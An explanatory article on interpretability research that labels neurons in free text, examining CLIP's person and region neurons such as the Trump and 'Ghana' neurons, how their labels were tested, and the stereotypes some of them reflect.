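# Unexpected concepts found by labelling neurons in free text, and which of them survived testing

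## What is an open-vocabulary neuron label, and what would show that it is right?

An open-vocabulary neuron label is a short free-text description, such as "dog faces" or "weddings", of what one unit in an artificial neural network responds to. A person may write it after looking at the pictures that activate the unit most, or a program may generate it. The practice is part of interpretability research, the study of what trained networks compute internally. It has turned up units for things no researcher had set out to find, including politicians, continents and moods. Showing that those units really respond to what their labels name requires separate evidence.

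### Neurons and their top-activating images

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. A neuron is one unit in a layer. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight set during training, adds up the results and outputs a single number, its activation. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example in which inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 produce an output of 0.666. Many networks also turn negative totals into zero, so a neuron is either inactive or active to some degree.

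In a convolutional network, a common design for images, the same small set of weights slides across the whole picture and gives one number at each location. These numbers form a coarse map of where the neuron was active. Most researchers count the whole map, or channel, as one neuron, though some use the word only for a single point on it. To compare pictures, researchers reduce the map to one number, for instance by averaging.

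A trained network has no built-in description of what each neuron is for. The usual way to find out is to run a large collection of images through the network and rank them by how strongly they activate the neuron. The highest-ranked are called its top-activating images. If they all show dentists, "dentist" is the obvious label. Labels are often based on very few images, commonly fifteen. That is one in 80,000 of the images in ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.2 million photographs. The ranking also depends on which images are in the collection. If none show dentists, a neuron that responds to dentists will have something else at the top.

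Feature visualisation does not need a collection of images. A program starts from random pixels and changes them step by step to raise the neuron's activation, until the resulting picture activates the neuron strongly. These pictures can be hard to read, but they sometimes settle questions that photographs leave open. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, that responds to both cat heads and cars. Feature visualisation produced a complete cat's head with whiskers, and also the chrome and corners of a car, so the researchers concluded that the neuron responds to two separate things, not just to a resemblance between cats' eyes and headlights. A neuron that responds to two or more unrelated things is called polysemantic.

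### How OpenAI trained CLIP

The best-known unexpected neurons come from CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learned from 400 million pictures paired with text from the internet, whereas earlier image classifiers mostly learned from pictures that people had sorted into a fixed list of categories. Its image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and its text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on batches of 32,768 pairs. For each batch, the training procedure compared every picture with every caption (more than a billion combinations) and adjusted both encoders so that the true pairs scored higher and the mismatches lower.

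CLIP was trained to match pictures with their captions, not to recognise a fixed list of concepts. Anything that helps with the matching is useful to learn, including the names, places and feelings that captions often mention. Goh and colleagues point out that a person captioning stadium photographs has to recognise the sport and may need to know the players. Neurons for cultural subjects are therefore less surprising than they first appear. The same training is a reason for caution about their labels, because it does little to make CLIP distinguish a subject from whatever nearly always appears beside it. All the CLIP neurons discussed here are in the image encoder, so when one responds to a word, the word is part of the picture, as on a street sign.

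Some concepts that CLIP handles well have no neuron of their own. OpenAI's researchers noticed that the model could often recognise that a photograph came from San Francisco, but they searched for a "San Francisco" neuron and didn't find one. Missing neurons and polysemantic neurons are both reasons to look beyond single neurons, and a common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features out of a very large number. It then reconstructs the original activations from those features as closely as it can. The features are often easier to interpret than neurons, but they still need labels, which can be wrong in the same ways as neuron labels.

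### Fixed lists and free text

Before CLIP, the standard automatic way to label neurons was to choose from a list. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a dataset called Broden, with annotations for 1,197 concepts: objects and their parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of the annotations mark exactly which pixels show the concept. For each neuron, the method sets a threshold that only 0.5% of the activations exceed, counting every location in every image, and keeps the regions above it. It then compares those regions with the marked regions for each concept and computes

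intersection over union = area in both regions ÷ area in either region.

The concept with the highest score becomes the label if its score is above 0.04, a low threshold that an overlap of 5% would pass.

The method can only return concepts that are in Broden. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron matching a perfectly understandable concept outside the dataset will score badly. Sometimes the neuron gets an approximate label instead. For one neuron in a scene classifier, a person had written "horizontal lines" and the method returned "crosswalk". Human raters also judged the labels by looking at fifteen top-activating images per neuron, considering only neurons that people had already found interpretable. In the network's last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of the descriptions that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted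 37% and 82%, and Bau and colleagues report that Broden's colours and textures matched only a minority of neurons there well.

A free-text label is not limited to a predefined list of concepts. Goh and colleagues labelled CLIP neurons by hand in 2021. For each neuron, they inspected its top-activating images, its feature visualisation and the English words that activated it most when rendered as pictures, and chose a label after looking at hundreds of examples. This is how Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov came across the first of these neurons, which responds to Spider-Man. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) then automated free-text labelling in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* with MILAN, a program they trained on human descriptions of neurons. They argued that methods with a predefined list cannot surface "novel or unexpected behaviors". MILAN's successors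 also generate text, mostly with general-purpose language and vision models. A CLIP label from 2021 is therefore based on many more pictures than a MILAN label, but also on the judgement of a small team that was free to present the neurons it found most interesting.

Some methods fall between fixed concept lists and free-text labels. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaces human annotations with a model that can mark any concept a user types in. The method no longer depends on existing datasets, but the user still has to think of the concept first. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) measures how much is missed by one list, the 1,000 category names of ImageNet. Its program starts from those names and has a language model propose alternatives. For 25% of neurons, on average, a proposed label won because generated pictures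 of it activated the neuron more strongly than pictures of the listed names did.

Free-text labels are harder to check, though. Network Dissection can score its labels because its dataset already records where each concept appears. A free-text label may describe a concept that has no annotated pictures, so somebody has to design a test before the label can be checked.

### What can become of a label

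Suppose that the fifteen top-activating images of an invented neuron all show dentists at work, and that somebody labels it "dentist". There are four ways in which the label can fare under testing, and a fifth status for labels that never get that far:

- The label holds. The neuron responds to dentists in new pictures, whatever they are wearing and wherever they are standing, and stays quiet for other people.
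- The label holds in a narrower or broader form. The neuron may respond only to dentists who are leaning over a patient, or it may respond to health workers of every kind.
- The neuron responds to a correlated feature. What activates it is a white coat, which most of the dentists in the collection happen to wear. A chemist in a white coat activates it equally well, and a dentist in a green tunic does not.
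- The neuron responds to several unrelated things. Dentists are one of them, and further down the ranking there are also, say, lighthouses.
- Nobody has properly tested the label. The only evidence for it is the set of pictures that suggested it.

Precision and recall help to tell these cases apart. Precision is the share of strongly activating pictures that show the labelled concept, and recall is the share of pictures showing the concept that activate the neuron. If the "dentist" neuron responds to all health workers, recall is high but precision is low, since many of the activating pictures show nurses. If it responds only to dentists leaning over a patient, precision is high but recall is low.

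Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the point with a made-up neuron for pets and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active for the dogs and the cat. (Their paper gives the two measures the opposite names, because it treats the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity.)

| Label | Precision | Recall | Intersection over union |
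|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that responds to pets, the label "animal" does as well as "pet" on precision, and "dog" and "cat" do as well on recall, so only a measure that combines the two picks out the right label. Even a combined measure can fail to distinguish correlated features. If nearly every dentist in the test pictures wears a white coat and hardly anyone else does, "dentist" and "white coat" will get almost the same score.

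### Tests that tell the outcomes apart

The simplest test uses new images. Whoever wrote the label has already seen the top-activating images, so agreement with those is no further evidence. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend testing a label on data that was not used to produce it. For the invented neuron, that means new pictures of dentists and new pictures of everything else. Where photographs are scarce, a text-to-image model can supply the pictures, as in *LINE*, but it has its own biases and is quite likely to draw a white coat when given the prompt "dentist".

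A good test also covers weak activations. In many studies, raters have looked only at a neuron's strongest images and decided whether the label fits. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, object that this leaves out the neuron's lower activations and pictures that show the concept without activating the neuron. Weaker activations are far more common than strong ones, and the lighthouses might appear only there. For a few CLIP neurons, Goh and colleagues collected images at many levels of activation and sorted more than 1,500 of them by hand. Cost is one reason such checks are rare. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation* estimates that having three people rate every image in a standard test collection for a single label would cost about $600, although careful sampling greatly reduces this.

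To detect a correlated feature, a tester needs pictures that show the concept or its usual companion without the other, such as dentists without white coats and white coats without dentists. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this search. For each top-activating image, the method finds the most similar image in the collection whose activation is below the neuron's average. In one example, a neuron for cartons is easy to mislabel "cat" because many of its top images show cats sitting in cartons. The neuron is only weakly active on similar pictures of cats without cartons, which counts against "cat".

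Another approach, used by Zaigrajew and colleagues, is to erase the labelled object with an image generator and leave the rest of the scene alone. When they erased a volcano or a steam train, the activation of the neuron with that label fell almost to zero. This shows that the neuron was responding to something in the erased area rather than the background. The test would not settle the dentist case, because erasing the person also erases the white coat. The generator also sometimes fails to remove the object, or leaves traces that might themselves affect the neuron.

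Ablation instead tests whether the network uses the neuron. The experimenter sets the neuron's output to zero, or to its average, and looks for changes in the network's behaviour. Feucht and Bau describe a scene classifier whose accuracy on ski resorts fell by 9 to 10% when a single "snow" neuron was removed. Experimenters can also force neurons to be active. In a network that generates pictures of buildings, activating "door" neurons at a chosen spot made the network draw extra doors, but only where a door made sense and never in the sky. The door experiment is good evidence for the label because the concept itself appears in the output. The snow experiment is weaker evidence, because removing a neuron can lower accuracy even if its label is wrong. For example, removing a neuron that detects white coats might make a classifier worse at recognising dental surgeries, even if the neuron had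 been wrongly labelled "dentist".

The last test is whether the neuron recurs in other models. Training involves chance, so a striking neuron in one network may be an accident. Goh and colleagues examined four CLIP models and found that some kinds of neuron recur in all of them and others only in some. Recurrence suggests that the data and the training method regularly produce such a neuron, but it does not confirm the label. If dentists wear white coats throughout the training data, a neuron that responds to white coats could appear in every model and be labelled "dentist" each time.

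## Do CLIP's person neurons respond to one person?

CLIP's person neurons seem to respond most strongly to one person, and more weakly to that person's associates and symbols. The best evidence comes from the Donald Trump neuron, the only person neuron that OpenAI's researchers tested in detail. For the others, the evidence is little more than the pictures and words that suggested their labels.

### Spider-Man, Jesus Christ and Hitler

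The Spider-Man neuron is number 244 in the penultimate layer of RN50x4, the mid-sized CLIP model where Goh and colleagues did most of their work. It responds to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, comic-book drawings of the character and a picture of the word "spider". Researchers call a neuron multimodal if it responds to the same subject in photographs, drawings and written words. Person detectors in earlier image classifiers were simpler. One in InceptionV1, for example, responds to photographs of faces in general and hardly at all to drawings of faces or to text.

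The neuron also responds to real spiders, spider-themed icons, and other heroes and villains from half a century of Spider-Man comics and films, so its label is too narrow. The neuron may even respond to two subjects, spiders and a superhero, that have little in common except a word. Because CLIP was trained on captions, the shared word could be enough to make one neuron respond to both.

The other examples are similarly broad. The Jesus Christ neuron responds to paintings of Jesus and to his written name, but also to crosses and crowns of thorns. The Hitler neuron responds to Hitler's face, to Nazi symbols, and to loosely related things such as German food. Goh and colleagues describe these responses without counting them, so readers can't tell how often the pictures that strongly activate the Hitler neuron show Hitler and how often they show German food.

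*Deep Sparse Coding for Invariant Multimodal Halle Berry Neurons* (2017) describes person neurons in an earlier network, which combined pictures of faces with written names. One neuron responded strongly to the actress Halle Berry's face or name when either was presented alone, and others responded in the same way to George Bush and Colin Powell. That network received faces and names as separate inputs, whereas CLIP's image encoder must recognize both in ordinary pictures.

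### The human "Halle Berry" neuron

The name came from neuroscience, and OpenAI made the same comparison when it announced the Spider-Man neuron. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) describes recordings from eight epilepsy patients. Surgeons had placed electrodes in the patients' medial temporal lobes, which include the hippocampus and are important for memory, to find where their seizures began. Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. When a picture produced a response, the researchers soon showed the patient three to eight different pictures of the same subject.

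One neuron responded to photographs of Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. It also responded to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, a role she had recently played, but not to other pictures of Catwoman, so the costume alone cannot explain the response.

Such neurons were a small minority. The electrodes recorded 993 units, which were either single neurons or small groups that the researchers could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same subject. Only eight responded to both pictures of a subject and its written name.

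Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that each cell represents one person. Eight of the 51 consistent units responded to two different people, or to a person and an object. The researchers could also show only about 90 pictures in a session. If a cell responded to just one of the thousands of people and things a patient knew, they would rarely have shown the right one. Since they did find responses, each cell probably responds to other things that they never showed.

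Later accounts fit this suspicion. The best-known neuron from the 2005 study responded to seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a report of a neuron for Oprah Winfrey that also responded, less strongly, to Whoopi Goldberg. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) shows a cell that responds to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three acted in *Rocky* films.

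Some neuroscientists have proposed that certain of these cells respond to faces that look alike, not to people whom the patient associates with one another. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the study behind this proposal showed each picture only once and used a weak threshold for counting a response, and that the responses came too late, at 438 milliseconds, to be part of visual perception. They concede that some responses may correlate with facial features. The dispute is ongoing, and Quian Quiroga is not a neutral party, since he discovered these cells.

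### Does the resemblance extend to the hippocampus?

Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus*, compared CLIP and other networks with existing brain scans of five people who had seen each of 50 pictures 35 times. For every pair of pictures, they calculated how much the patterns of activity differed in the hippocampus and in each network. A network matches the hippocampus well if the pairs that produce very different patterns in one also do so in the other.

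As a group, networks trained on several media, such as pictures and text, matched the hippocampus better than networks trained only on pictures or only on text. CLIP did not do significantly better than ResNet, an image classifier of similar design, but the study had five participants and may have been too small to detect a difference between two networks.

Even a clear win for CLIP would have revealed little about person neurons. The pictures showed ordinary categories from ImageNet, not celebrities. The scans measure voxels, which are blocks of tissue containing many thousands of neurons each, and Choksi and colleagues had to restrict the analysis to the 30 most active voxels to get a usable signal from the hippocampus. Arruda and Quian Quiroga note that neighbouring neurons in this part of the brain usually respond to unrelated things, so a scan can't show what each one responds to. The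 comparison also uses only the differences between whole patterns of activity, so CLIP could have scored just as well if it represented Spider-Man with a hundred neurons together instead of a single Spider-Man neuron.

### How OpenAI's researchers tested the Trump neuron

Researchers can run millions of images through CLIP, whereas a neuroscientist can show a patient only about a hundred. This let Nick Cammarata, one of the OpenAI team, examine the Trump neuron well beyond its top-activating images. The team divided the neuron's range of activations, from most negative to most positive, into equal intervals and took a fixed number of images from each. The images came from data of the same kind as CLIP's training data. Very strong activations are so rare that the team had to check millions of images to fill the outermost intervals.

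The labeller sorted about 650 of these images into categories without seeing how strongly each one had activated the neuron. Seeing this could have biased the labels for borderline pictures. For example, someone who knows that a picture of a crowd activated the neuron strongly may start looking for a red cap in it.

Activations have no natural unit, so the resulting plot shows them in standard deviations from zero. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. (Values this high would almost never occur on a bell curve, but neuron activations have much longer tails.) "Related to" is a fairly loose standard, since the neuron also responds to caricatures, effigies, "Make America Great Again" hats and references to "The Wall".

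For the next test, the researchers chose images by who was in them, not by how strongly they activated the neuron. They searched Google Images for Trump and ten others, each "giving a speech at a microphone", and kept only clear photographs of the person's face. Because the setting was the same, a neuron that responded to politicians at lecterns should have responded about equally to all eleven. The neuron responded most strongly to Trump, and more weakly but still positively to Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, who had both worked closely with him.

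Goh and colleagues concluded that the neuron's response roughly follows how closely people associate somebody with Trump, and is strongest for Trump himself. They avoid the term "concept neuron", which neuroscientists have used for the human cells, because it might encourage readers to overinterpret the artificial neurons. They prefer to think of these as topic features, which are active for a cluster of related things. The neuron's response to the photographs of Pence and the hats supports that choice.

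Unexpectedly, images about black and gay rights consistently gave strongly negative activations, but the sample contained only four of them. The researchers therefore searched for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten images for each term without checking their activations first. Most of these images had activations between about −3 and −6 standard deviations. Rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. were at −4 or below, while a picture of several black teenagers with raised fists was only at −2.5.

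The team was right to test the unexpected pattern on new images, but 20 images from one search engine is a small sample, and they did not report a comparison with, for example, other kinds of protest. The practical effect is also limited, because these values come from just before the step that turns negative totals into zero. Later parts of CLIP therefore receive the same zero from this neuron for a rainbow flag as for any picture that leaves it slightly below zero.

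Trump was the only person for whom the team found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. They suspect that people who appear often in the training data and provoke strong reactions are more likely to have one. OpenAI collected that data in 2019, and the researchers think data from 2016 would probably have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron as well. Chris Olah, a member of the team, offered a similar explanation in a 2024 interview, covered in The Daily Dot's *AI scientists found models are independently developing ‘Trump neurons’* (2024). The CLIP models were trained separately but on the same collection of pictures and captions, so "independently" needs some qualification.

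### Precision is not recall

The figure of over 90% is the neuron's precision at its strongest activations. It does not measure how many Trump pictures the neuron misses, or what it responds to most of the time. Goh and colleagues say that such plots show precision but not recall, because they took the same number of images from every activation interval, although some intervals contain far more images than others.

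An invented example shows how much this can hide. Suppose researchers run ten million images through a network and examine a neuron labelled with a politician's name. For the last column, each image counts as 35 standard deviations of activation if it is in the top row, 15 in the second, 3 in the third, and zero in the rest, whatever the image shows.

| Activation (standard deviations) | Images | Related to the politician | Precision in this interval | Share of total activation |
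|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 30 | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 2% |
| 10 to 30 | 20,000 | 6,000 | 30% | 16% |
| 2 to 10 | 500,000 | 10,000 | 2% | 82% |
| below 2 | 9,479,000 | 8,100 | 0.09% | 0% |

Of the images that activate this neuron most strongly, 90% are related to the politician, but about 92% of its total activation comes from unrelated images. Recall is also poor, since only 900 of the 25,000 related images in the collection (3.6%) activate the neuron above 30 standard deviations.

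A plot of the kind OpenAI made would not reveal the missed images. If a labeller took 50 images from the bottom row, the expected number showing the politician would be 0.04. If the row contained 200,000 images of the politician instead of 8,100, recall would fall to 0.4%, but the labeller would still expect to see only about one among the 50.

Goh and colleagues do not give the numbers needed to repeat this calculation for the real Trump neuron. The microphone photographs provide some evidence about recall, because the researchers chose them by person and not by activation. But they all show a face clearly, and the researchers acknowledge that an image search may not return typical examples. How much the gap matters depends on the purpose. Somebody who wants to find pictures of Trump can set a high threshold and ignore weaker activations, but anyone studying what the neuron contributes to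 CLIP has to account for them too.

### A retest in 2025

In the master's thesis *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, Bocini (2025) retested ten neurons in the same CLIP model, including the Trump neuron (number 89). OpenAI's online catalogue of neurons was no longer available, so Bocini first had to rebuild it.

Bocini's test supported the basic finding. Bocini collected new pictures of Trump from the web, and they activated the neuron far more than the comparison pictures did. The difference between the two averages was 8.36 times the typical spread within each group. This is strong evidence that the neuron distinguishes Trump from most other things, but Bocini reports no separate comparison with Trump's associates, so the test does not show how well the neuron distinguishes him from Pence.

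The Trump neuron's response was less stable than people's recognition of the same pictures. Bocini added noise to the images, shuffled parts of them, or made small changes calculated to mislead the network, and kept only versions in which people could still recognise the subject. The neuron scored 0.24 on a scale where 1 means that the average activation did not change. The score does not distinguish rises from falls, but the activations fell in Bocini's worked example of a sailboat neuron. If the Trump neuron's activations also fell, it responds much less to many pictures in which a person still sees Trump, which would be a problem of recall.

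Bocini also made feature visualisations of the neuron, which activated it more strongly than any of the photographs. They looked like abstract, psychedelic patterns, and none of the participants recognised Trump in them. An extremely high activation therefore does not guarantee a picture of Trump, but this is fairly weak evidence against the label because the method did little to keep the images natural, and CLIP would be unlikely to receive anything like them from the internet.

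In an ablation test, Bocini also set the neuron's output to zero, and separately doubled it, and measured how far this moved the vector (list of numbers) that CLIP finally produces to describe the picture. The Trump neuron scored 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, the second-highest result of the ten. By the thesis's formula, this is an average shift of about a third of the vector's length. The neuron therefore has a substantial effect on CLIP's output for pictures of Trump.

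The test doesn't show whether that effect has to do with Trump's identity. Bocini measured the shift only on pictures of the labelled subject, and recorded its size but not its direction. Removing any very active neuron might move the output a long way. A more informative experiment, which nobody appears to have published, would remove neuron 89 and check whether CLIP still matches Trump's picture with his name and Pence's picture with Pence's.

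The nearest equivalent comes from a face-recognition network. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, found units in the network that were selective for particular faces, and showed by manipulating the network that these units were important for recognising people. The network's only task was to tell faces apart, so the result does not carry over to a CLIP neuron that also responds to hats and slogans.

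### People without a neuron

Most of the people CLIP can recognise have no neuron of their own. Goh and colleagues found that the model represents them with combinations of neurons, often for related subjects. For example, the Trump neuron helps represent Pence. The team found no Jennifer Aniston neuron like the one found in humans, but they did find a neuron for *Friends* that responds to her.

A later experiment showed that one person can be removed from CLIP without first finding such a neuron. In *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient* (2024), researchers changed a single layer of a CLIP model so that pictures of Elon Musk no longer matched his name. This only slightly affected matches for the other people they checked. They edited a whole layer, and their model had a different architecture from RN50x4, so Musk's identity could still be spread over many neurons.

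## Do CLIP's region neurons respond to places or to what goes with them?

CLIP also has neurons for parts of the world. Their labels are harder to test than a politician's name, because a photograph can show a politician directly but can show a continent only through things that go with it, such as flags, landscapes and the people who live there. OpenAI's researchers examined one region neuron closely and found that it responds strongly to the names and flags of African countries. Its medium activations are far more common and seem to be mostly responses to people's ethnicity.

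### What activates a region neuron

According to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, region neurons respond to the names of countries and cities, to local architecture, clothing and wildlife, to public figures, and to the faces of the region's most common ethnic group. They also respond to the local script if it isn't the Roman alphabet. The look of the writing seems to be enough, because the researchers found no case in which CLIP connected a word in Arabic, Chinese or Japanese writing with its meaning.

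The best evidence linking these neurons to places comes from maps. When the researchers gave CLIP an unlabelled world map, region neurons responded to the matching part of it. Australia neurons responded most around the Gulf of Carpentaria and the Cape York Peninsula, and Africa neurons around the Gulf of Guinea, which are all distinctive stretches of coast. A neuron that only detected flags or faces wouldn't be expected to respond to a coastline, which looks like neither. However, neurons for small areas such as New York may not respond to a world map at all.

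The regions vary greatly in size. A Northern Hemisphere neuron responds to bears, moose, coniferous forests and the top third of the map, while another neuron covers only the West Coast of the United States. A neuron for a large region often does not fire when a neuron for a smaller region inside it is active. The general United States neuron, for example, rarely responds to the names of American cities. A test of its label on those names would show poor recall, even though the label describes its other responses well.

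The set of regions also differs from model to model. All the CLIP models the team examined have an Australia neuron, but some have no UK neuron. How often a country appears in the training data does not fully explain this. The researchers suggest that a region is less likely to have its own neuron when it fits naturally into a larger region. In models without a UK neuron, a Europe neuron seems to cover the UK too, whereas Australia is both a country and a continent. Africa sometimes has one neuron and sometimes several.

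### How many region neurons are there?

To estimate the number of region neurons, the researchers listed geographic words, made up of the names of continents, countries, provinces and cities, the matching adjectives and names for inhabitants, and currencies. They then found the five English words that activated each neuron most when rendered as pictures. All five were on the list for 64 neurons in RN50x4, or 2.5%, and for between 2% and 4% of neurons in the other CLIP models.

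This rule misses neurons whose top words are only indirectly geographic, such as "hockey" for Canada or "volkswagen" for Germany. The team therefore grouped the neurons by how many of their top five words were on the list, and estimated what share of each group was regional. By a fairly conservative definition, about 4% of all neurons were regional, or roughly 100 in RN50x4. The figure could be as high as 8% if the definition also includes neurons that respond to both a region and something unrelated, or that have a region only as a secondary subject.

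The team estimates that about 4% of the regional neurons are for Africa, which has about 20% of the world's land and 15% of its people. Many Western countries, by contrast, have their own neuron, or several for different parts of the country. CLIP may still tell African countries apart by combining neurons, as it does to identify most individual people.

### The neuron that responds most to "Ghana"

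RN50x4 has neurons for three regions within Africa, and the researchers chose one of them for closer study. They call it the East Africa neuron, but the word that activates it most is "Ghana", the name of a West African country. They don't explain the mismatch. The neuron may respond to countries on both sides of the continent, or the label may be wrong. Mislabelling it would have been easy, because the researchers say they lacked the cultural knowledge to interpret the differences between the Africa neurons. A feature visualisation of the South African one contained the word "Imbewu", which they then learned was the title of a South African television drama.

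Nick Cammarata sorted more than 400 images by the same blind method as for the Trump neuron. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national signs, including maps, television networks, mobile phone companies and the endings of national web addresses. The plot's caption also lists people among the strongest activations, though the article's main text does not. At medium strength, most of the images seemed to be about ethnicity. The neuron's activation was negative for the British flag, the Tesla logo and people who were not of African descent.

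This was the first neuron in which the team had seen such a clear change between medium and strong activations. Someone who looked only at the strongest images would see Ghanaian flags and write "African countries", which would be right for those images. "People of African descent" would better describe the much larger number of medium activations, and many of these people live outside Africa, in cities such as Atlanta or Paris.

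The researchers' explanation is that any picture of a person contains some information about ethnicity, which is weak evidence of where the picture comes from. Flags are stronger evidence but rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a collection has a million pictures and 10,000 of them come from Africa.

| What the picture shows | Pictures from Africa | Pictures from elsewhere | Share from Africa |
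|---|---|---|---|
| a Ghanaian flag | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| a Black person | 4,000 | 40,000 | 9% |
| anything | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1% |

A flag raises the chance that a picture is from Africa from 1% to 83%, and a Black person raises it to 9%. A neuron whose activation followed the strength of this evidence would respond strongly to the flag and weakly to the person. But there are over 700 times as many pictures of Black people as of flags, and ten out of eleven pictures of Black people come from outside Africa. Even that neuron's activity would therefore come mostly from pictures of people outside Africa.

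The Ghana neuron may work like this, or it may respond separately to African countries and to Black people. Testing it on pictures of Black people in Chicago, white people in Nairobi, and Nairobi streets without people would help distinguish these possibilities, but nobody appears to have published that test. In either case, later parts of CLIP could use the neuron to detect ethnicity. The team found separate neurons for age, gender and moustaches, but reports that CLIP tends to represent ethnicity through its region neurons.

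Images made with CLIP's help have shown the same mixture of nationality and ethnicity. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023) describes an image generator that used CLIP to measure how well its picture matched a prompt. Given a photograph of a Black person and the prompt "an American person", the generator lightened the person's skin. This is a single example, and it does not show which neurons were responsible.

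### Countries in later models

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on a newer type of CLIP model and tested its country labels against similar countries. One feature responds to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement at Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another responds to the Brandenburg Gate, German football shirts and Oktoberfest, but not to landmarks or sporting events elsewhere in Europe. These results rule out the broader labels "South America" and "famous buildings".

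Stevens and colleagues then looked for a Brazil feature in DINOv2, a model trained on pictures without captions. The best candidate also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but its top-activating images were lamps. They conclude that captions are what allow a model to learn about countries. They based this comparison on inspecting a small number of pictures, mostly of landmarks, symbols and events. It is still unclear whether a Brazilian face would activate the Brazil feature, which is the question the Ghana neuron raises.

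Together, CLIP's features carry information about places. In *G^3* (2022), a simple classifier given all of a frozen CLIP model's image features identified the correct country for about 61% of Google Street View pictures. This doesn't show that any single neuron can do the same.

The best ablation evidence comes from models that answer questions about pictures. In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that were active more often for one culture than for any other, and switched off up to 1% of a model's neurons at a time. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points on questions about the matching culture and by 0.6 points on questions about others. Switching off random neurons lowered it by 0.2 points. The effect was much less specific in LLaVA, with drops of 1.4 and 0.6 points. Some sets of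 neurons also affected a related culture. For example, switching off those for Egypt noticeably changed results on questions about the Oromo of Ethiopia.

These experiments show that some neurons matter more for one culture than for others, but they involve large groups of neurons, and only in the part of the model that produces the answer. Zhao and colleagues did not experiment on the image encoder, where CLIP's region neurons are.

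### Neurons for immigration and terrorism

Many CLIP neurons have some other main subject but also respond weakly to part of a world map. Goh and colleagues call them "secondarily regional". An entrepreneurship neuron responds to California, and a neuron for cold responds to the Arctic. An angel neuron responds to California and to the words "Los Angeles", perhaps only because of the similar spelling. Similar spelling may also explain why another neuron responds to both Philadelphia and the Philippines.

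A weak response to one part of one map could be an accident, so the researchers recommend checking that the neuron responds to the same region on several maps and to the names of countries or cities there. Passing both checks makes an accident unlikely, but the neuron could still link the subject to the region because of either a fact about the world, as with cold and the Arctic, or a stereotype in the captions.

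The researchers suspected that two neurons reflect stereotypes. One responds to both illegal immigration and Latin America, and the other to both terrorism and the Middle East. They describe such links as Americentric or even racist. They found a milder American slant when they combined the neurons that respond to Russia on a map. The combination responded strongly to Pepe the Frog, a cartoon that American white nationalists have used as a symbol and that Russia allegedly promoted. The researchers doubt that Russians would see the frog as a symbol of their country.

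The terrorism neuron responds to pictures of the words "Terrorism", "Attack", "Horror" and "Afraid", and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". To check that this was not a peculiarity of one neuron, the team compared the words across the whole layer. They rendered each word as a picture, ran it through the image encoder, and recorded the activations as a vector, which they call an image-based word embedding. They then compared vectors by cosine similarity:

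cosine similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of the two vectors. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Before comparing two words, the team subtracted the average vector for 10,000 English words from each word's vector. All the pictures show black text on a white background, and the neurons that respond to this make the vectors for any two words similar. Imagine a layer with only three neurons, which respond to printed text, war and sport. The word "battle" might give (10, 1, 0) and "tennis" (10, 0, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.99. If the average word gives (10, 0, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the similarity drops to 0. In CLIP, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" had a similarity of about 0.98 without the subtraction, which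 is almost no evidence about their meanings.

With the subtraction, the similarity between "Terrorist" and "Muslims" was 0.52. The only words that scored higher with "Terrorist" contain "terror". The association is therefore visible in the layer as a whole, but the layer includes the terrorism neuron, which could account for a good part of the 0.52 if it is very active for both words. Repeating the calculation without that neuron would have been a stricter check. The test also used only printed words, so it can't show how CLIP treats photographs of Muslims. The researchers give no similar figure for immigration and Latin America.

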